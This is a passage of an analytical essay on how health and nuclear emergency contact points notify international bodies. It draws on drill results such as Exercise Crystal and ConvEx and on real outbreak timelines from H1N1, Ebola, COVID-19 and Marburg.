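The answers also depended on which ministries sent data. Nearly 95% of the offices could get information on a new strain of human influenza, 61% on infectious disease in animals and 29% on a radiological spill. Only 6% received surveillance data from their energy ministry. In most of these countries, the focal point would have had to ask someone else whether a radiological event had happened. The fieldwork took place during the H1N1 pandemic, when offices were dealing with a new influenza strain daily, which may have raised the influenza figure.

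The 24-hour deadline seemed reasonable to 89% of respondents, but 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify. A similar share had answered yes to the narrower 2019 question. Officials seem to consider the deadline fair and to blame the clearance process when they miss it. Interviewees in 2009 called such delays inevitable.

### Two hours against three days

The two time limits are hard to compare because the nuclear one starts when the state learns of a general emergency, while the health one starts only after the assessment. Under Annex 1 of the Regulations, every state should be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, which allows a fair comparison.

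| | General emergency at a nuclear site | Possible international health emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the event | Operators classify it from plant conditions | Up to 48 hours |
| State to international hub | 2 hours | 24 hours after assessment |
| Hub acknowledges | 15 minutes | No limit in the Regulations |
| Hub to all states | 2 hours | "As soon as possible" |
| Longest time until the hub knows | 2 hours | 72 hours |
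| Longest time until all states know | 4 hours | No fixed total |
| Legal force | Suggested objectives | Binding 24-hour duty to notify |

The nuclear regime is 36 times faster than the health regime at getting an alert from the event to the international hub, though only the health regime's time limits are legally binding. Governments may accept a strict limit more readily when missing it has no legal consequence. Most of the gap, however, comes from the nature of the emergencies. A reactor has gauges, and its engineers decide years in advance which readings indicate each class of emergency. An outbreak first shows up as a few sick people whose doctors disagree about the cause. Of the focal points surveyed by Anema and colleagues, 68% wanted more worked scenarios for training and half wanted threshold numbers of cases for particular diseases. Such thresholds would have made their task a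 little more like that of a reactor crew.

The slower timetable may still be adequate for most outbreaks, which spread from person to person over days, but it suits fast ones poorly. If cases double every three days and a state takes its full 72 hours to notify WHO, the outbreak will by then be twice as large as when doctors first reported it.

### Messages that fail

An alert sent to an outdated address can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose WHO emails a verification request on a Friday evening to an epidemiologist who has moved to another ministry. Her old mailbox still exists, so the message doesn't bounce, and WHO's mail system records a successful delivery. The state's duty officer is at work but never sees the request, and the state's 24 hours to respond run out on Saturday evening. An institutional mailbox that whoever is on shift can open prevents this, as do regular checks of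 contact details.

The 30-minute rule in the IAEA manual makes the sender responsible for following up a message that nobody acknowledges. Without this rule, each side can reasonably assume that the other is handling the matter, since the sender has sent the message and the hub doesn't know about it. The rule works only if a person acknowledges the message. An automatic reply shows that a server is running, and an official who mistakes it for an acknowledgement will not follow up by telephone.

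The Centre faces the same difficulty on a larger scale when it writes to every state. If each of 173 states has a 95% chance of reading an alert within an hour, about nine will not have read it by then. The Centre can manage to ring nine offices if it knows which ones they are. A website helps because its operator can check who has logged in, whereas an email leaves no such record unless somebody answers.

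In June 2008 a message from the Krško nuclear power plant in Slovenia went wrong in another way. NEK, the plant's operator, published a timeline in *Information on unusual event* (2008). At 15:07 on 4 June the crew noticed a growing leak of cooling water from the primary circuit, the loop that carries water through the reactor. The leak, which settled at about three cubic metres an hour, soon exceeded the limit at which the plant had to shut down. The crew declared an "unusual event" at 15:56 and disconnected the plant from the grid at 19:31. The Slovenian Nuclear Safety Administration told the IAEA's Centre that no radiation had escaped and that this was the lowest of its four emergency levels, according to an agency statement that the blog AtomWatch reposted in *IAEA monitors Slovenia nuclear plant after alert* (2008).

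Slovenia's alert reached the European Commission at 17:38 local time, an hour and 42 minutes after the declaration (European Commission, 2008). The Commission runs ECURIE, an alert system for radiological emergencies that the European Community set up in 1987 after Chernobyl. DW's *EU Issues Alert After Incident at Slovenian Nuclear Plant* (2008) reported that the system notified all 27 member states at once. But the Slovenian regulator had sent neighbouring countries a notice on a form marked "exercise". The environment minister, Janez Podobnik, admitted this to reporters the next day and called it "a genuine human error", according to DW. His Austrian counterpart, Josef Pröll, asked why the directly affected neighbours had been "confronted with a test announcement".

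The accounts disagree about which countries were misled, for how long and when. Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental group, named Austria, Croatia and Hungary and wrote that the mistake left them uninformed for "some hours". In a press report on AtomWatch (2008), Podobnik said that his officials spotted and corrected the mistake within minutes, while Pröll listed the misled countries as Austria, Italy and Hungary. Nuclear Engineering International's *Krsko coolant concern* placed the confusion later, when the EU system sent out its general warning and some governments heard that it was a training exercise.

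Slovenia had no unusual event to report before 15:56, and the EU-wide alert went out soon after 17:38. If that alert was correctly labelled, Austria, Hungary and Italy can have been misled for at most about an hour and three quarters. Croatia did not join the EU until 2013 and was not among the 27, so it may have waited longer for a clear message. It also had the most at stake, since its border is about ten kilometres from the plant and its capital, Zagreb, is roughly forty. Bellona reported that the IAEA also notified Slovenia's neighbours, including Croatia, by a route that did not depend on EU membership.

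No harm followed, because no radiation escaped, and the Convention probably did not even require Slovenia to report the leak. The offices did everything that a routine check of contact points would test. The regulator was on duty and used real addresses, and the neighbours received a genuine message from the right sender, but the form was labelled as an exercise, which meant they should ignore it. This mistake is harder to catch than the opposite one, because people who receive an exercise on a real form will be alarmed and ring to ask, while people who receive a real alert labelled as an exercise have no reason to ring.

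Practice may make the error more likely. An office that sends several exercise messages a year and one real alert a decade will know the exercise form much better than the real one. The IAEA keeps a separate exercise version of its monitoring system, which makes the two harder to confuse, but a hurried official can still log in to the wrong one. A recipient can guard against the error by telephoning the sender whenever an unscheduled exercise message arrives or two channels disagree about whether an event is real. On the afternoon of 4 June, a call from Vienna to the regulator in Ljubljana would have established whether the event was real.

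## Testing whether contact points answer

A national contact point is useful only if somebody answers. WHO and the IAEA both run drills to check this. The longer public record comes from WHO's Western Pacific regional office in Manila, which has tested health offices almost every year since 2008.

### Exercise Crystal

The Manila office runs a yearly drill called IHR Exercise Crystal. It invites the region's health authorities, invents an event such as an outbreak of a new influenza, and records whether it can reach each one and what they then do. In *Exercise Crystal*, Goddard, Khut and Samaan (2025) compiled the results of the 16 exercises held from 2008 to 2024. All three work for the regional office, so they were judging their own employer's exercise, though some of the results they published are poor. The office held no exercise in 2009, when the H1N1 influenza pandemic kept the focal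 points in frequent contact with WHO anyway.

Eleven of the 16 scenarios involved respiratory viruses. The others included a deliberate release of *Francisella tularensis* (the bacterium that causes tularaemia), a radiological event in 2023 and an outbreak of the insect-borne Oropouche virus in 2024. The researchers tracked six measures. Each mean below is the average of the yearly percentages.

| Measure | What counted as success | Exercises with data | Mean |
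|---|---|---|---|
| Email | WHO reached the office by email during the exercise | 16 | 99% |
| Telephone | WHO reached the office by telephone during the exercise | 15 | 64% |
| Tele- or videoconference | The office joined a group call at the start or end | 12 | 73% |
| Notification | The office emailed WHO to notify the invented event | 14 | 80% |
| Event Information Site | The office emailed WHO information for other states to read | 14 | 77% |
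| Other sectors | The office contacted another agency, or the exercise staff playing one | 9 | 73% |

WHO failed to reach four participants by email in 2008 and one in 2011, but has reached every participant by email since. Telephone results have not improved. WHO got through to an average of 63% of participants in the first five exercises and 62% in the five from 2020 to 2024.

In the 2024 exercise, all 35 participating offices joined the group call, but WHO reached only 21 of them by telephone. The other 14 had a working connection and staff willing to take part. The most likely reason they could not be reached is that the group call was scheduled and the telephone calls, like those in an emergency, were not.

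### Who counts, and on which number

The percentages cover only the offices that took part. From 2008 to 2015 WHO invited the region's 27 parties to the Regulations, except in 2014, when it ran a joint exercise with a food safety network for the 11 countries that belonged to the network. Since 2016 it has invited all 37 countries and areas, including territories that are not obliged to have a contact point of their own. Calculating the telephone percentages out of everyone invited changes them much more in some years than in others.

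| Year | Invited | Took part | Reached by telephone | Share of participants | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 27 | 21 | 18 | 86% | 67% |
| 2015 | 27 | 26 | 21 | 81% | 78% |
| 2016 | 37 | 28 | 8 | 29% | 22% |
| 2017 | 37 | 30 | 26 | 87% | 70% |
| 2020 | 37 | 27 | 20 | 74% | 54% |
| 2022 | 37 | 24 | 12 | 50% | 32% |
| 2023 | 37 | 33 | 20 | 61% | 54% |
| 2024 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 60% | 57% |

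WHO reached 20 offices by telephone in both 2020 and 2023, but the published rate fell from 74% to 61% because six more offices took part in 2023. Wider participation is a good thing, and a region could improve its figure by letting its weaker offices skip the test.

Over the 15 exercises with telephone data, WHO sent 469 invitations, 376 offices took part and 243 answered the phone, or 65% of participants and 52% of those invited. An office that declines an exercise may still answer a real call. If all the absent offices would have answered, the share of those invited would be 72%, so the true figure for the region lies between 52% and 72%. In 2019, when only 14 offices took part, at least five countries stayed away because they were dealing with measles outbreaks.

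WHO reached 8 of 28 participants in 2016, which is hard to believe as a measure of how the offices performed. It had reached 21 the year before and reached 26 the year after. WHO first invited the territories in 2016, but their addition cannot explain why at least 13 fewer of the other offices answered than in 2015. More likely, that year's calls differed in some way, such as their timing or how staff recorded them. Goddard and colleagues list changes in how WHO monitored the exercise among the limitations of their study, but do not discuss 2016 in particular.

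The exercise overstates how reachable the offices are. Its first objective was to check that WHO could reach focal points on their registered contact details, but the measure also counts offices that WHO reached on "alternative details that had been provided". A focal point whose registered number no longer worked could supply a new one for the exercise and still pass, but WHO would be calling the old number during a real outbreak at night.

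The offices also know that the exercise is coming, because WHO invites them to it. A manager can therefore make sure that the right person is at her desk with the phone on, when the test should find out whether someone would be there without notice. The published results do not give the hours at which WHO rang, and an office that answers every call in an exercise might answer none at three in the morning. For these reasons, 64% probably overestimates the share of offices that would answer a surprise call at a random hour. Some bias may instead lower the figure, because an official already dealing with the exercise by email may see no reason to answer a call from an unknown number.

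The yearly totals also don't show whether the same offices fail each time. If every office answers 64% of calls, WHO could reach 95% of offices by trying each one at three separate times (1 − 0.36³). If instead 64% of offices always answer and 36% never do, calling again would achieve nothing, and WHO would need to find out what is wrong at about 13 particular offices. Both patterns would produce the same mean. Regional staff presumably know which is closer to the truth, since they have the records for each office, but Goddard and colleagues published totals without naming countries.

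### From answering to acting

Exercise Crystal also tests what offices do after they answer, and the results depend heavily on the scenario. In the radiological exercise of 2023, 30 of 33 offices notified WHO, one of the better results in the series. Exercise staff recorded only 17 contacting another agency, so at least 13 notified WHO without any recorded contact with a body such as their nuclear regulator. Staff could see only emails, so some of these offices may have telephoned. Only 14 offices sent information for the Event Information Site, the lowest share in any year. The Ottawa survey also found that few focal points had data from their energy ministries in 2009 and 2010.

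The pattern reversed in the 2024 exercise, when only 20 of 35 offices (57%, the lowest share since 2011) notified WHO of the Oropouche outbreak but 31 sent information for posting. At least 11 offices therefore gave WHO material to share with other governments without making the notification that should have come first. Goddard and colleagues describe notification as having improved over time, with some variation between years. The earlier data support this description, but the 2024 result does not fit it well. Perhaps officials who had practised on influenza for years were less sure that an insect-borne disease met the criteria for notification.

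Neither measure has a time limit in its published definition. An office succeeded if it sent the email "during the exercise", so the figures don't show how many offices would have met the 24-hour rule. They also don't show who approved the notification. Because the outbreak is invented, a participating office could skip the minister's signature and look much quicker than it is. To test authority to act, the organisers would have to ask each office to get its usual approvals from the usual people, and time how long that takes.

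### ConvEx-1 and the nuclear network

The IAEA sorts its exercises into three levels. ConvEx-1 is the simplest, ConvEx-2 tests whether states can exchange information and arrange help quickly and correctly, and ConvEx-3 simulates a disaster for a day or more. In ConvEx-1, the Incident and Emergency Centre sends an alert to states and international organisations to test whether they can respond at any hour. The competent authority and the Centre must make contact "within a set time frame", according to the IAEA's *Preparing to Assist in a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency Under all Circumstances* (2020), and the Centre also confirms the state's registered contact details. This check improves on Exercise Crystal, where a substitute number can count as a success. The IAEA's description does not specify the time frame or the number of tests a year.

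The exercises already had this layered form in 2001, when competent authorities first met as a group in Vienna. The IAEA's *Report of the First Meeting of the Competent Authorities* (2001) lists 107 participants, with representatives from 58 parties to the two conventions and eight other member states. The meeting recommended that a National Warning Point respond immediately to a ConvEx-1a test, a variant of the basic drill.

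It also usefully suggested that at the next level, in a ConvEx-2a exercise, the warning point should contact its competent authority and include the time of that contact in its reply to Vienna. In a country like Austria, where a police or interior ministry desk receives the alert, an answer from the desk is weak evidence that the alert will reach a specialist. If the desk answers 99% of calls and can then reach the on-call specialist 80% of the time, an alert reaches somebody who understands it in 79% of cases, but a test that stops at the desk would record 99%.

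An IAEA official presented the results of recent communication tests to the 2001 meeting, which "expressed concern at the results with some contact points". The report does not give the number of contact points that failed or name their states. Participants also found several errors in the list of contact points the IAEA distributed. Because the details changed often, they asked the Centre to check the list instead of waiting for states to send corrections.

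The meeting asked the competent authorities attending to work with the Centre to fix the problems. This was sensible but limited, because a state that neglects its contact point is also less likely to send someone to a week-long meeting in Vienna. At the time, 83 states were party to the Early Notification Convention, and at least 25 of them were not represented at the meeting.

The IAEA has since replaced much of the system, including the website, but it publishes little about whether contact points now respond better. Neither its 2020 description of ConvEx-1 nor *Strengthening Global Cooperation on Nuclear Emergency Preparedness*, its account of the twelfth meeting in June 2024, gives a response rate or other results from the exercise. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Responses to Nuclear and Radiological Emergencies*, participants at the tenth meeting, in 2020, reaffirmed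 that they would test the arrangements in the 2019 manual and asked for a mobile version of the USIE website, which would help specialists woken at home.

More detail is public about the larger exercises, though they give less evidence of which contact points answer. In a ConvEx-2b exercise, 35 countries practised asking for and offering help over three days in March 2020, while many of the officials and the Centre's own staff worked remotely because of COVID-19. That is better evidence of resilience than a drill under normal working conditions. But the countries had signed up and knew the dates, and the IAEA said it would post its evaluation on USIE, where only officials can read it.

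ConvEx-3 exercises took place in 2001, 2005, 2008, 2013 and 2017. The IAEA had planned one for 2012 but postponed it after the Fukushima accident. Morocco made the only offer to host it, even after the Centre faxed every competent authority in November 2011 to ask states with nuclear power programmes to reconsider. The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) Exercise Report* (2014) evaluates 17 participating states besides Morocco in separate sections. Participants could choose which evaluation questions applied to them, so the sections are not a sound basis for ranking states. The report is labelled "limited distribution" but is available on the IAEA's website, and it shows that an evaluation can name the states it covers.

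### Scores against calls

Each party to the International Health Regulations must also score its own capacities on a five-point scale every year and send WHO the results in the States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Report. A state may also invite a Joint External Evaluation, in which visiting experts from other countries and organisations give their own scores. Both cover the focal point, but they deal largely with arrangements, such as whether the state has designated an office and has written procedures for it. A telephone call tests one number at one moment, so a country can deserve a high score and still miss the call.

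Goddard and colleagues recommend reading Exercise Crystal together with these self-assessments, but they do not compare the two, and nobody outside WHO can do so without country names. The scores alone cannot show how far to trust them, but WHO could quickly check the regional office's files for countries that give their focal points top marks yet have missed three of the last five calls.

Offices' own reports can also be compared with the test calls, though more loosely. In the 2019 worldwide survey, about one focal point in ten reported having no system for round-the-clock access, while in a typical Exercise Crystal WHO failed to reach more than one participant in three by telephone. Goddard and colleagues also note that 96% of offices in that survey said they knew how to contact WHO, while on average 80% notified WHO of the simulated event. They cite another study in which focal points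 seemed less confident about using the Annex 2 decision instrument than about knowing it: 88% rated their knowledge of it as excellent or good, but only 67% gave the same rating to their ability to use it to assess a possible international emergency.

These comparisons are rough, because the surveys covered the world and the exercise covers one region. By contrast, all but two focal points answered the 2019 telephone tests in the Americas. The Americas also have many small island states, so the difficulty of paying for a night desk in such states may not explain the Western Pacific's result. Unless the two regions rang at different hours or applied different rules, the Americas have found a way of keeping telephone numbers current that the Western Pacific could copy. The offices' own reports may then be roughly right about some regions and badly wrong about others.

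### How much a clean record proves

A contact point that passes two tests a year for five years may still be unreliable. An office that misses a quarter of all calls has about a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of passing ten tests in a row. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that would still give a clean record at least one time in twenty. For *n* tests, all passed, the bound is the failure rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For ten tests it is 26%.

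The bound is the worst case that the record cannot rule out, so a best guess would be lower. Someone who knew nothing about the office beforehand, and thought every failure rate equally likely, would put the chance of its missing the next call at one in twelve, or about 8%. That may be acceptable for a rumour about an outbreak, but most governments would want a lower risk for a reactor accident across the border.

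The same formula gives the number of test calls an office must answer without a miss to show a given reliability. For 99%, (0.99)ⁿ must fall below 0.05, which first happens at 299 calls. If the office misses one call, the requirement rises to 473.

| Reliability to be shown | Clean calls needed | Two tests a year | Monthly tests | Weekly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | About 15 years | 2.4 years | 7 months |
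| 95% | 59 | About 30 years | 4.9 years | 14 months |
| 99% | 299 | About 150 years | 25 years | 5.8 years |

An annual exercise cannot come near these numbers. A focal point that answered the telephone in all 15 Crystal exercises with telephone data could still be missing up to 18% of calls.

The calculation assumes that calls are independent and that the office stays the same, and both assumptions are too optimistic. Failures cluster, because a disconnected number fails every time until somebody replaces it. Staff also change. If a fifth of them leave each year, only about a third of those who passed the first tests are still there after five years (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so a successful call in 2021 is weak evidence that a call will be answered in 2026. For the same reason, 299 successful calls spread over 25 years would not show 99% reliability, because most of the staff tested in the early years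 would have left. A contact point can demonstrate that level only by handling many calls in a short time.

An office that uses the line for ordinary business every week also tests it every week, with no extra work. The 2001 meeting suggested using the IAEA's website for both routine and emergency messages, provided that the site kept the two apart. The Krško case shows why that separation matters. Routine traffic arrives mostly in office hours, however, so it rarely tests the line at other times.

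Measuring a whole network's answer rate takes far fewer calls than measuring each member's. If WHO rang all 196 focal points once and 186 answered, it would know that the network's rate at that time of day was about 95%, give or take three percentage points, but almost nothing about any single office that answered. A regime could therefore publish a sound figure for the network after one round of calls, but would need years to certify its members.

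### How often, how unexpectedly and how openly

Frequent tests help prove reliability, but they are more useful for finding dead numbers. About 39 of the 196 focal points lose their main official each year. If each departure left a number that nobody answered, and WHO tested once a year, a dead number would go unnoticed for six months on average, and about 20 offices would be unreachable at any given time. Monthly tests would reduce that to fewer than two. Departures do not always break the line, especially where the office uses a shared duty telephone, so 20 is an upper limit, but monthly tests would reduce the number of unreachable offices by the same proportion.

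Ringing 196 offices every week means 10,192 calls a year. At five minutes each, they would take about 850 hours, or half of one full-time post, which the hub could manage. The calls would be a burden mainly for officials who sleep beside the phone. If the calls came at random hours, about 41 of the 52 each year would fall outside office hours, and each member of a six-person rota would take about seven of them. Monthly calls would cut that to one or two. An office with somebody awake all night can easily take weekly calls, so the hub might set the frequency by how each state staffs its office.

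Testing at unpredictable times matters more than testing often. Suppose an office answers 98% of calls in working hours, which make up 22% of the year, and 60% at other times, for an overall rate of 68%. It would have an 82% chance of answering all ten test calls if they came in working hours, but only about a 2% chance if they came at random hours. A government that chose the hours of its own tests could believe for years that this office was excellent.

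Scheduled exercises are still useful. Officials cannot rehearse a radiological notification with four ministries in a surprise call at midnight, and Exercise Crystal has evidently taught many offices to notify. But training offices and testing them require different rules, and the Crystal figures come from an exercise intended to do both.

Anyone making a surprise test call should say that it is a test as soon as somebody answers. The caller should then ask for something that an answering machine or a person who happens to pick up the phone could not do, such as ringing the specialist on duty and reporting when the specialist replied. This is a small-scale version of the 2001 proposal for ConvEx-2a. The caller should use only the registered number, and if that number fails, the office fails the test even if a colleague's mobile works.

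Governments have some reason to want test results kept private. A state that fears public embarrassment may stop taking part, and a published list of countries that never answer at night might interest a smuggler of radioactive material. A network can easily address the first problem by counting a state that stays away as not reached, unless it can point to a real emergency such as the 2019 measles outbreaks. Staying away would then gain the state nothing. The second problem is more serious. A network could address it by publishing its overall response rate promptly but naming an office only after, say, three missed calls in a row and a private warning, which gives the state time to fix the problem first.

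A response rate means little without a few other facts. Exercise Crystal's published results include the number of offices invited, so readers can tell that 60% of participants in 2024 was 57% of the region. They leave out the hour of each call, how long the office took to respond and whether the caller used the registered number. The IAEA's competent authorities, who meet every two years, heard test results worrying enough to record at their first meeting in 2001, but the public report on them contains no numbers.

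## How health focal points performed in real outbreaks

In 2025 WHO sent governments 255 verification requests, and they answered 61% within 24 hours. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies*, took both figures from WHO's annual report on the Regulations. He writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group, and complains that WHO did not explain what became of the other 100 or so requests. Still, giving a percentage is an improvement on the report for 2023, where WHO said only that delays continued.

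Exercise Crystal cannot produce such an average, because people readily answer questions about an invented outbreak. But an average does not show whether an officer failed to reply because she never saw the request or because her minister would not let her. Day-by-day accounts of individual outbreaks come closer to showing this.

### Mexico and the United States, April 2009

The H1N1 influenza pandemic was the first big test of the 2005 Regulations. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* (Zhang, Lopez-Gatell and colleagues, 2013) reconstructed the weeks before WHO declared an international emergency.

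| Date in 2009 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | Mexico's epidemiology directorate issues an alert about influenza-like illness in Tlaxcala |
| 1 April | HealthMap, a website that gathers outbreak news, carries local reports of a "mysterious" illness in La Gloria, Veracruz |
| 7 April | Mexico's reference laboratory finds an influenza A virus that it cannot type in a sample from La Gloria |
| 10 April | A Canadian media-monitoring system alerts WHO to La Gloria |
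| 11 April | PAHO asks Mexico's focal point to verify the reports |
| 12 April | The focal point confirms the outbreak and calls it a potential international emergency |
| 18 or 21 April | The United States notifies WHO of a new influenza virus in two Californian children |
| 22 April | Mexico reports unusual pneumonia in young adults, probably linked to La Gloria |
| 23 April | Canadian and American laboratories find the same virus in both countries' samples |
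| 25 April | WHO declares an international emergency |

Mexico answered PAHO's request within about a day, on Easter Sunday, 12 April. WHO's review committee dated the request to the same day. Hugo López-Gatell, the focal point, was also Mexico's director general of epidemiology, so he could assess the outbreak himself. He co-authored the 2013 paper and was therefore judging his own conduct, but the committee's account agrees with his on the main points.

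Mexico's messages were prompt, but their content was not as good. When WHO worried a few days later that the pattern resembled SARS, Mexican officials quickly replied that laboratory tests had found no link to a SARS-like virus "or even a flu virus", although the national laboratory had already found influenza A in the La Gloria sample. The reply may have concerned other patients. Either way, no laboratory in Mexico could have identified the new strain, because the probes for it did not yet exist.

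The American notification is a useful comparison because few focal points have better laboratories behind them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified the swine-origin virus in one child's sample on 14 April and in the other's on 17 April. Zhang and colleagues date the notification to 21 April, while *Global health security and the International Health Regulations* gives 18 April. Counting from 14 April, the United States took four or seven days to report a type of virus that states must always report. If the assessment ended on 17 April, notification on 18 April would just meet the 24-hour limit.

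Accounts differ on whether WHO and PAHO moved fast enough. Miguel Ángel Lezana, who directed Mexico's National Epidemiology Center, said that PAHO should have acted sooner on the alerts it received in mid-April. On 1 May the health minister, José Ángel Córdova, attributed these remarks to a "confusion". Zhang and colleagues estimate that the world could have responded about a week earlier at best, which would not have stopped the virus from spreading. Katz (2009), in *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, was more positive and credited recent international plans and agreements with helping the first notification.

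Mexico passed all three tests of a contact point but suffered for it when some countries cancelled flights and several banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada, although pork was not a source of infection. Ten years later, a third of the offices that Packer and colleagues surveyed said fear of damage to tourism or trade affected how promptly they sent notifications.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

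A small boy in Meliandou, a village in south-eastern Guinea, died at the end of December 2013. He was probably the first victim of the Ebola epidemic. Health workers in the area alerted the ministry in Conakry on 10 March 2014. WHO later reported that its African regional office had opened a file on 13 March for suspected Lassa fever. A French laboratory identified Ebola about a week later, and Guinea notified WHO on 23 March.

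Guinea took 13 days after the ministry's first alert to formally notify WHO. An unexplained illness that kills health workers already meets two of the four Annex 2 criteria, so officials did not need to identify the virus before notifying WHO. With 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification, they should have done so by 13 March. The delay did less harm than it might have because WHO had already heard about the illness and the samples were on their way to a laboratory.

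Far more time passed after Guinea notified WHO. Liberia confirmed cases at the end of March, Sierra Leone in late May and Nigeria in July. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the notification, when it had counted 1,779 cases and 961 deaths. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, concluded in July 2015 that there had been "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. The Associated Press had by then published internal messages showing that in early June senior WHO staff had discussed declaring an emergency and feared that the affected countries might see it as a "hostile act".

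Unanswered telephones caused none of these delays. For about ten weeks, nobody in Guinea with the power to notify WHO knew of the outbreak, and after Guinea's notification WHO hesitated for more than four months before declaring an emergency. A perfect focal point in Conakry could have saved about ten days between those two delays. When Ebola struck the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, the Director-General declared an emergency on 17 May, after the virus had crossed one border, into Uganda, according to APA News' *WHO chief calls for new global health architecture amid crisis* (2026). To act at the same stage in 2014, WHO would have had to declare an emergency by the end of March.

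### Wuhan, December 2019 and January 2020

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, which leak online |
| 31 December | The commission publishes a bulletin reporting 27 cases, which WHO's office in China finds on its website. Taiwan emails WHO |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO sends China a verification request |
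| 2 January | WHO's representative in China writes to the National Health Commission and repeats the request |
| 3 January | China replies, reporting 44 cases, 11 of them severe |
| 5 January | WHO informs all states and publishes its first notice |
| 11 January | A team in Shanghai releases the virus's genome |
| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |

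WHO first learned of the Wuhan cluster from a bulletin its own staff found, not from China's focal point. Its April 2020 timeline gave the impression that the Wuhan health commission had reported the cluster to it, but a fuller version in June corrected this.

If both dates are in the same time zone, the reply came between 24 and 72 hours after the request. China therefore missed the 24-hour limit for supplying the information it had, which included at least the 27 cases that Wuhan had already published. It may have met the easier requirement of sending an initial reply or acknowledgement on time. Michael Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, told reporters in July 2020 that Chinese officials had got in touch as soon as WHO asked, and that states had 24 to 48 hours to verify an event. The Regulations do not provide for the extra 24 hours.

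A day or two was the smaller part of the delay. On 3 January, the date of the reply, China's National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the disease without permission. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that state laboratories had decoded the genome by then, more than a week before the public saw it. A Shanghai team released it without official approval, and the authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day for "rectification".

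Sam Halabi, one of the researchers behind the 2019 survey, said on WHO's podcast *Make Me Smarter on IHR* that there was evidence that provincial or even municipal officials were not sure what to do with the information, given the national duty to report. He added that the exact chronology was still unknown. If he is right, part of the delay happened before the information reached anyone who could speak to WHO.

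Two reviews of the early response to COVID-19 drew different lessons. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, judged in May 2021 that WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January 2020. It found the alert system too slow and too deferential, and wanted WHO to be able to publish outbreak information immediately without a government's approval. The review committee on the International Health Regulations reported the same month and kept closer to the existing treaty. According to WHO's podcast, the committee found that there had been too much emphasis on focal points, as if they were meant to solve every problem with the Regulations. It wanted to hold the responsible authorities to account instead. It also noted that nobody monitored whether states met their deadlines, and asked WHO to publish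 this information each year.

The Panel's proposal would have helped more in January 2020. WHO was already getting answers, but they were incomplete, and it relied on China's goodwill to get more.

### Taiwan's email

Taiwan is neither a member of WHO nor a party to the Regulations, because China claims it as a province. Since 2009 it has had a contact for exchanging outbreak information with WHO, but neither side is obliged to reply to the other. On 31 December 2019 its disease control agency emailed WHO about news reports of at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan. The agency wrote that the local authorities did not believe the illness was SARS and had isolated the patients, and that it would be grateful for any information WHO could share.

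In April 2020, Taiwan and WHO argued over whether the email was a warning that WHO had ignored. Taiwan said any health professional would take the isolation of patients as a sign that the disease might spread between people. WHO replied that the email did not mention such spread, which is correct. The email repeated press reports and contained a question, and WHO's office in China had the Wuhan bulletin the same day, so WHO probably learned little from it.

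The loss was more likely on Taiwan's side. Taiwan says neither WHO nor the mainland's disease control agency gave it a useful answer. It began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan that same day. A party to the Regulations would have read WHO's posting on the Event Information Site on 5 January and could have asked China's focal point directly. Taiwan responded early anyway, partly because its officials remembered SARS and assumed the worst. A government without that experience might have waited for information from the network.

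### South Africa in 2021 and Tanzania in 2025

South Africa reported the Omicron variant much faster. The earliest sample known to WHO when it named the variant dated from 9 November 2021. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa sequenced the virus, South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November, and its health minister and scientists told the public the next day. WHO classified it as a variant of concern on 26 November. The exchange between the government and WHO took two of the 17 days from sample to classification.

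South Africa had advantages that Guinea and Wuhan lacked. The pandemic was almost two years old, South African laboratories were already looking for variants, and nobody had to argue about whether a new one mattered. Other countries still restricted travel, as they had in the earlier outbreaks. Britain stopped flights from six southern African countries on 26 November and others followed, which the South African government called "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

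Tanzania may have had such reactions in mind when it responded to reports of an outbreak in January 2025. On 10 January WHO received what it called reliable reports from sources inside the country of suspected Marburg virus disease, a relative of Ebola, in the north-western region of Kagera. On 14 January it published a notice of nine suspected cases, eight of them fatal. The health minister, Jenista Mhagama, said that all samples had tested negative. On 20 January President Samia Suluhu Hassan confirmed the outbreak alongside WHO's Director-General in Dodoma. It ended in March with ten confirmed or probable cases, all of them fatal.

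Ten days passed between WHO's first information and official confirmation, and for most of that time Tanzania's government denied the outbreak. A focal point can be staffed around the clock, reply promptly and have correct contact details, and still pass on a denial. Outsiders do not know what Tanzania's office knew, or whether its staff wanted to give a different answer. WHO could go public because it had other sources, and its notice warned neighbouring Rwanda and Burundi six days earlier than they would otherwise have been warned.

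### Who tells WHO first

WHO has long said that more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources, including the media. In *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, WHO official Hardiman (2012) described the focal points' main role as giving official, accurate information on events WHO had first heard about informally. The problems he listed included contact details that failed in urgent cases and delays in clearing messages.

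Unofficial reports are probably earlier as well as more common. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* found that outbreaks first reported by nongovernmental sources became public about ten days sooner than those first reported by governments. The difference was not statistically significant, which the study attributes to its small sample. Governments got faster over the study period, which began in 1996. The comparison is of limited use for judging focal points because most of the outbreaks predate them.

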